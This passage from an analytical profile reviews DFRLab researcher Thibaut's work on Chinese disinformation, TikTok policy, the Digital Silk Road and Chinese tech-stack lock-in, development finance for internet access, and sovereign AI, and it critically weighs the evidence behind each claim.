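Plung and Thibaut wrote that Chinese disinformation about the release of wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant "likely contributed" to anti-Japanese violence in China, including the fatal stabbing of a Japanese child in Shenzhen in September 2024. This was their most serious claim about the effects of disinformation, but they offered no evidence about the attacker's motive.

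The paradox in the title is that Japan promotes digital governance abroad while its own administration relies on old technology. In 2020, only 7.5 per cent of administrative procedures were available online, and 95 per cent of businesses still used fax machines. Plung and Thibaut argue that this reliance makes Japan slower to respond to disinformation and to coordinate with allies. Their argument is reasonable for the government's response, but the use of fax machines has little effect on whether people believe false posts.

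Some later campaigns targeted Japanese politics more directly. BusinessWorld reported that 35 X accounts linked to a Chinese misinformation campaign had attacked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi around her February 2026 election victory. According to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances*, OpenAI also banned a ChatGPT account linked to a Chinese law enforcement agency that was part of an effort to undermine her.

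### AI-made content about Venezuela

After US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, Thibaut examined the Chinese response in DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV released an AI-generated video in English that parodied a popular meme song and mocked American interventions in Iraq, Syria and Venezuela. Fake accounts on X promoted the video, and others used AI-made images and clips to claim that the US wanted Venezuela's oil.

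CCTV published the video on its own account, so its origin is clear. Thibaut was more careful about the accounts on X, which she called "likely linked to Chinese sources". They behaved like bots and resembled Spamouflage, which mixes political posts with generic spam. The resemblance is useful evidence, but other operators can copy Spamouflage's style, and the article gives neither the number of accounts nor a test that would rule out other explanations.

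The video received over 2.1 million likes in China but barely any genuine response on X. Figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online manipulation, also suggest limited success abroad. ISD's *United in opposition* reports that Russian state-linked posts about the operation averaged nearly 900 likes and shares, almost three times the average for Chinese state-linked posts.

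Thibaut saw the memes as the start of a new style of state messaging, modelled on Donald Trump's posts. She argued that China only needs to create enough doubt among American allies and people who are already sceptical, not to convince everyone. She may be right, but confirming it would take surveys of those groups before and after they saw the material, because likes and shares don't measure doubt.

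### TikTok and rules for all platforms

In her 2023 interview, Thibaut said she had not seen enough public evidence to judge how Beijing might manipulate TikTok's algorithm. Researchers had, however, documented suspected Chinese campaigns on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube for years. She wanted a "platform-agnostic" approach, with the same rules on foreign influence for every platform, regardless of its country of origin. She added that people would not use only Western platforms forever, and that rules should also cover harassment and privacy.

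She developed this position with Rose Jackson and Seth Stodder in DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), which drew on expert roundtables and interviews. They agreed that Chinese ownership created a distinct risk because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help the country's intelligence agencies and allows the state to detain or prosecute those who refuse. They found no evidence that Beijing had used TikTok systematically against the United States, although employees of its parent company, ByteDance, had accessed American journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks.

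Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut argued that banning TikTok would leave most of the problem in place, because China could still buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and run influence campaigns on American platforms, where researchers had found far more of them than on TikTok. They therefore called for basic data protection and transparency requirements across the industry.

The comparison between platforms may miss some campaigns on TikTok, which gave researchers no data access before February 2023. A government that controls a platform's owner could also change what users see without creating fake accounts. The report acknowledges that outsiders could not tell whether this was happening, and it demands transparency partly for that reason. But disclosure rules would work poorly if a company had secret orders to conceal something, so TikTok might also need special measures. The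 report allows for this by advising policymakers to separate urgent risks specific to TikTok from wider weaknesses in American law.

In February 2025, Thibaut and Ryan DeVries wrote about Americans who had moved to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, while TikTok's future in the United States was uncertain. According to DFRLab's summary, they argued that the move created propaganda opportunities and censorship challenges for China.

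### The report on "narrative infrastructure"

DFRLab plans to launch a report at the Atlantic Council event *Examining China’s narrative infrastructure and global influence* on 7 December 2026. The report covers the institutions, technologies and distribution channels that Beijing uses to spread its preferred messages, including state media, local partnerships, digital platforms and AI. According to Newsroom America, it explores how this network operates across borders and what its expansion means for geopolitical competition.

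Thibaut will speak at the event with Katja Drinhausen, who heads the Mercator Institute for China Studies' work on Chinese politics and society. The moderator will be Sarah Cook, who founded China Rights Analytics and Advising. They will also discuss how governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society can respond. The announcement does not identify the report's authors or describe its findings.

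## China's export of AI and digital infrastructure

Chinese companies build many of the networks that carry information in developing countries, and they increasingly supply AI that runs on them. China promotes much of this business as the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) examines how the Digital Silk Road works and what democratic governments could offer instead. Iria Puyosa and Konstantinos Komaitis, senior fellows at the Democracy + Tech Initiative, contributed to the report, which came out in February.

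Thibaut sees an economic and a political purpose in China's export of AI and digital infrastructure. Chinese technology firms can make more than they can sell at home, and security concerns have closed parts of the Western market to them, so they need customers elsewhere. Beijing also hopes that those customers will support its ideas about how states should govern technology, which would add to its discourse power.

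### From cables to AI services

Chinese planners first set out the idea in 2015. Until 2019 they concentrated on hardware such as fibre-optic cables, telecommunications networks and equipment for "smart cities". A dataset that Thibaut cites contains 21 central government plans from those years.

From 2019, Beijing mentioned the Digital Silk Road much less. The United States was pressing other countries to avoid Chinese equipment, and association with Huawei, China's largest telecommunications supplier, had become politically damaging. Provincial governments kept using the label, and the same dataset contains 42 provincial documents for 2021 alone.

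The central government returned to the idea in October 2023, when Xi told a Belt and Road forum that cooperation was moving from hard connectivity to "soft connectivity". The term covers standards, training, services and AI governance diplomacy.

These document counts show what officials wrote, and companies may have built just as much when officials wrote less. Thibaut acknowledges that digital projects remained a high priority after the name went out of use. The phases also overlap. A Chinese plan from December 2017 already called for common standards in AI and 5G, and Chinese firms are still building data centres abroad.

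Scholars disagree about whether the Digital Silk Road is a centrally directed strategy or a loose slogan. Thibaut calls it a flexible framework in which Beijing sets broad priorities, while provinces and companies decide much of what happens. In Southeast Asia, for example, Tencent and Alibaba sought political support by presenting already-planned investments as Digital Silk Road projects. The number of participating countries is also unclear. China had reportedly signed cooperation memoranda with 17 by the start of 2024, but looser definitions include about a third of the roughly 140 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative.

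The sums are equally uncertain. AidData, a research group that tracks development finance, estimated that China had committed or financed over $74 billion in Digital Silk Road projects by 2021. AidData and the think tank RAND also identified 155 Chinese-funded projects, worth $4.5 billion, that used or enabled AI, but that count ends in 2017, before today's language models existed. Thibaut thinks China has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in total in the digital economy abroad, but she warns that she inferred this from estimates that are not comparable.

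If the framework is this loose, a Chinese company's contract abroad is weak evidence of a central government plan. Thibaut is not always this cautious, and elsewhere describes the bundling of AI with ports and traffic systems as "state-directed". Both descriptions can be true if companies bundle products for profit and state banks make the bundles cheaper.

### How the Chinese tech stack creates lock-in

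Thibaut's central argument about technology is that Chinese firms increasingly sell a "Chinese tech stack", meaning networks, cloud services, applications and governance rules supplied together. Buying one layer makes it more convenient to buy the next from the same source, and each added layer makes it more expensive to switch away.

Telecom networks are the base layer of the digital infrastructure China exports. By 2021, Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70 per cent of its 4G networks. The company offers low prices with the help of state-backed credit and trains local engineers on its own equipment.

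A government has a reason to choose a compatible cloud service if it already has a Chinese network and engineers who know how to use it. Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia also commonly cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Some deals offer local control as well. In Saudi Arabia, Alibaba licenses its technology to a cloud company that Saudi Telecom Company operates and holds a 55 per cent stake in. This satisfies the demand for national ownership, but the company still depends on Alibaba's core technology.

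Applications come next, including digital identity, traffic management and surveillance. Huawei claims to have supplied more than 700 cities with its "Safe City" systems, which combine cameras with police and government data. Once a city has connected its records and cameras to one system, changing suppliers means moving the data, replacing software and retraining staff.

Rules are the top layer. If officials base technical requirements on Chinese standards, other suppliers have to adapt their products to compete. By the end of 2023, China had 108 standards agreements with 65 national, regional and international bodies. Thibaut describes them in one place as tying infrastructure loans to Chinese standards, and in another as cooperation agreements meant to ease trade. Cooperation agreements would create much weaker lock-in than loan conditions.

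Thibaut uses COSMOPlat, an industrial internet platform from the appliance maker Haier, as an example of a layered system. The bottom layer is cloud infrastructure, the middle layer is shared software and AI tools, and the top layer is applications that factories can customise. Companies can quickly combine functions to suit a production line, and more than 100 factories worldwide use the platform's tools.

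COSMOPlat shows how the upper layers depend on the lower ones, but Thibaut gives no example of a customer who tried to leave and could not. She also praises modular systems as the democratic alternative to the Chinese stack, although COSMOPlat is modular too. It matters more whether a customer can replace one of COSMOPlat's modules with another company's product.

Thibaut reports that Chinese firms own 25 per cent of data centres in Brazil and hold 55 per cent of "cloud clusters" in Singapore and the entire market in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. These figures measure different things, so they do not establish how dependent each country is on Chinese firms. American cloud providers can also lock customers in, and they own about 70 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure.

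### Open AI models and UN diplomacy

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release AI models that others can download and adapt. According to Thibaut, these models compete with leading American ones at a much lower cost, and many tasks can run on cheaper hardware, including Huawei chips that trail the best available. Language coverage is another attraction. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, including Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 supports 12.

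Thibaut argues that open models make the whole stack more appealing. Open models could also weaken the stack, because a government that has downloaded a model can run it on another company's cloud. Lock-in is more likely when a government buys the model as a managed service, such as Alibaba's Bailian platform, which hosts and customises models for clients.

China combines these sales with diplomacy at the United Nations, where it presents AI governance as a matter of development and national sovereignty. In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping countries build AI skills and capacity. China also works closely with the Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries, which lets it get its preferences into joint positions that carry more weight than a proposal from China alone.

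Thibaut suggests that countries with Digital Silk Road projects may become more receptive to China's positions. She names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Serbia and Cuba as consistent supporters on AI, and attributes their support more to practical needs than to ideology. However, of these six, she lists only Nigeria and Cuba as members of the UN group that China founded with Zambia to promote AI capacity-building. The unanimous resolution also does little to show which countries are China's allies, because every country accepted it.

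Her best statistical evidence comes from Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner, who found that countries receiving more commercially oriented Chinese finance voted more like China at the UN. Their data cover 2000 to 2014, before the Digital Silk Road began, and provide no direct evidence about AI.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, though Thibaut's main text misdates the proposal to August. She expected China to promote new AI bodies because it has little influence in Western-dominated ones such as the OECD, and the organisation's launch in July 2026 fits that expectation. She did not predict who would join or what it would achieve. The launch does not show whether Chinese infrastructure wins political support. Researchers could test this by comparing the organisation's members with countries that have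 similar development needs but fewer Chinese networks.

### Weaknesses and recommendations

Thibaut finds weaknesses in China's approach. Surveillance systems often arrive without public consent or proper oversight, and loans can strain countries already in debt. AidData found that some Chinese lenders require borrowers to put commodity revenues into accounts the lenders control. In poorer commodity exporters, the balances in these accounts equal, on average, more than 20 per cent of a year's public debt payments to foreign creditors.

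Projects can also leave a country dependent on outside expertise. Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband network expanded internet access, but local companies mostly got low-value work and learned too little to run the system. Some governments have become wary of Chinese technology for security reasons, and India has banned many Chinese apps. These cases suggest lock-in has limits, although banning an app is far easier than replacing a national network.

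Thibaut advises democracies to compete with China through better offers instead of opposing it in every international body. She recommends presenting AI as a means of development and combining talks about AI rules with infrastructure, cloud services and local AI tools that do not depend on one supplier's hardware. She also wants democracies to train officials, engineers and researchers, and to write AI norms with regional bodies such as the African Union. She urges them to do more in organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD while countering China's influence at the International Telecommunication Union. She also proposes a branded programme of legal, technical and financial help, possibly with a "Digital Commons Fund" for civil society and local innovators.

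The financial part may be hardest to deliver because Thibaut would rely partly on the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, a G7 programme she calls underfunded.

She recommends using the language of "AI for development", inclusive growth, accountability and data justice, because these appeal to partner governments more than "safety" or "democratic values" alone. Many of these governments will not treat AI governance as a priority unless it helps with jobs, health care or public services. This advice is about persuasion and does not mean she considers safety unimportant. One of the forums she recommends, the Hiroshima Process, began in the G7 and deals with risks from the most advanced models.

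In her report, Thibaut takes no position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024), which she wrote with four others, comes somewhat closer to these topics. It discusses AI-guided drones and calls for international standards for state-backed AI, but it focuses mainly on what governments might do with these systems.

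### A more American plan

Four months before Thibaut's report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), which draws on interviews and case studies in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Chilukuri and Scanlon agree with Thibaut that the initiative has no clear master plan and that the West should not copy China's state-led model.

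Thibaut describes a revival of the Digital Silk Road since 2023. According to another account, the label has largely disappeared because the initiative succeeded and became part of China's wider policy. Both may be right, because Thibaut also notes that companies sometimes advertise their connection to the initiative in China and play it down abroad.

The CNAS proposals are addressed mainly to the US government. Chilukuri and Scanlon want a White House council on strategic competition, technology specialists in embassies, and a new agency combining the government's trade and investment bodies. They would focus on six technologies, including undersea cables, satellites, cloud services and AI, in the countries that matter most to American security. Thibaut writes for democracies as a group and more often starts with what partner governments want.

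The sharpest disagreement is about Chinese equipment. Chilukuri and Scanlon suggest that Washington could require countries to divest from China-linked digital infrastructure before they qualify for a strategic technology partnership. Thibaut would help partners combine suppliers and keep the ability to switch, without making them choose between camps. Her approach is more realistic for a country whose network Huawei has already built, since replacing it could cost more than the partnership is worth. But a mixed system could leave the security risks in place, so sensitive government networks might still need stricter rules.

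### Financing internet access

Thibaut has written about financing with Jochai Ben-Avie, a technology policy specialist and investor. In their first article, *Connecting the other half of humanity is the deal of the century* (DFRLab, March 2025), they argued that the United States could compete with Chinese loans through "blended finance", in which public or charitable funders take on extra risk to attract private investors.

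Their example is a development fund in which the Dutch development bank FMO agreed to bear the first $111 million of losses, supported by a $25 million guarantee from the MacArthur Foundation. Private investors would lose money only after that protection ran out, and the insurer Allianz and others put in about $1 billion. The fund shows that the method can attract money, but not that rural internet providers can earn the returns investors want.

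The article made ten proposals for reforming the US development finance agency, the DFC, which reportedly had only three loan officers with expertise in digital technology. Congress then passed a law renewing the agency in December 2025. In January, DFRLab's *DFC reauthorization is here* (2026) compared the law with the proposals, including these:

| Proposal in March 2025 | What Congress passed |
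|---|---|
| Raise the $60 billion investment cap | Cap raised to $205 billion |
| Let the agency work in more countries | Allowed, including in some high-income countries with limits |
| Let it reinvest its profits from equity | $5 billion fund authorised, but no money provided |
| Stop requiring notice to Congress for deals above $10 million | Threshold raised to $20 million, with new reporting on equity |
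| Help local internet providers prepare for investment | Help authorised after investment only |
| Pay for demonstration projects | No explicit authority |

The new cap is also close to the $240 billion that Chilukuri and Scanlon had requested. Ben-Avie and Thibaut welcomed it but warned that a larger budget would not create expertise or good projects. Energy for Growth Hub, an energy think tank, considered the equity fund an imperfect solution, but the one that could get done.

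In *Financing the future of connectivity* (June 2026), Thibaut and Ben-Avie write that the projects most likely to connect poorer areas need between $200,000 and $10 million, which is too much for most charities and too little for development banks. They propose supporting three to five specialist intermediaries that would collect money from large investors and divide it among small internet providers.

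Cost is another obstacle. A workshop participant told Thibaut and Ben-Avie that the DFC lends at about 2.5 percentage points above its own borrowing cost. Another estimated that around 80 per cent of Chinese-financed projects above $10 million in Africa do not earn enough to repay their loans or meet expectations. If that is correct, the DFC could lose heavily by matching Chinese terms on similar projects. They expect small local providers to use money more efficiently, but much of their evidence comes from people who work in this kind of finance. Ben-Avie co-founded Connect Humanity, one of the intermediaries they name. The report discloses this and states that he no longer has an operational role there.

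These publications differ in tone from Thibaut's February report. The March 2025 article appeals to President Trump's "America First" investment policy and promises to counter China, language that the February report warns can put partner governments off. The article was written to persuade U.S. policymakers, but officials in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia can read it too.

### State-backed AI and rules for data

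Some governments would prefer to depend on neither China nor the United States. In July 2024, the chip designer Nvidia was promoting "sovereign AI", a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. That month, in DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap*, Komaitis, Esteban Ponce de León, Trisha Ray, Thibaut and Kevin Klyman warned that the idea could help authoritarian governments justify state control of technology.

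They describe three traps. Countries that develop AI separately may cooperate less on its risks and restrict the exchange of useful data. Governments may claim sole authority to decide what rights people have, and increase surveillance to collect national data. They may also use state-backed models to spread an ideology or identify opponents as threats. China already censors the output of its domestic models.

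The essay accepts that countries have good reasons to want more autonomy, including the fear that the United States could cut off services, and it recognises that there are several ways to pursue sovereign AI. Its warnings apply best to governments that restrict data and control what models can output. A country can buy chips to build a model in its own language without doing either.

Events have since strengthened the case for autonomy. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch". The US government has also adopted the language of sovereign AI for its own exports, but Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that buyers can decide how to use the exported systems while still depending on American chips,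 models and cloud services.

Complete independence may be impossible for most countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an argument that resilience, the ability to withstand outside shocks, is a more realistic aim. Thibaut's February report takes a similar approach, emphasising open standards and the freedom to change suppliers.

According to DFRLab, her doctoral research examined the social and political reasons why countries' rules on cross-border data diverge. Her biography does not give the conclusions, but *The sovereignty trap* contrasts Chinese leaders, who want control over data partly to protect the party's political security, with other governments, which may want it to develop their economies and improve public services.

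China restricts what data can leave the country, but Thibaut and Ben-Avie report that it is also building processing hubs in free trade zones and telecommunications gateways to bring in foreign data and combine it with domestic data. An interest in both political control and economic advantage could explain both policies, while privacy alone would not.
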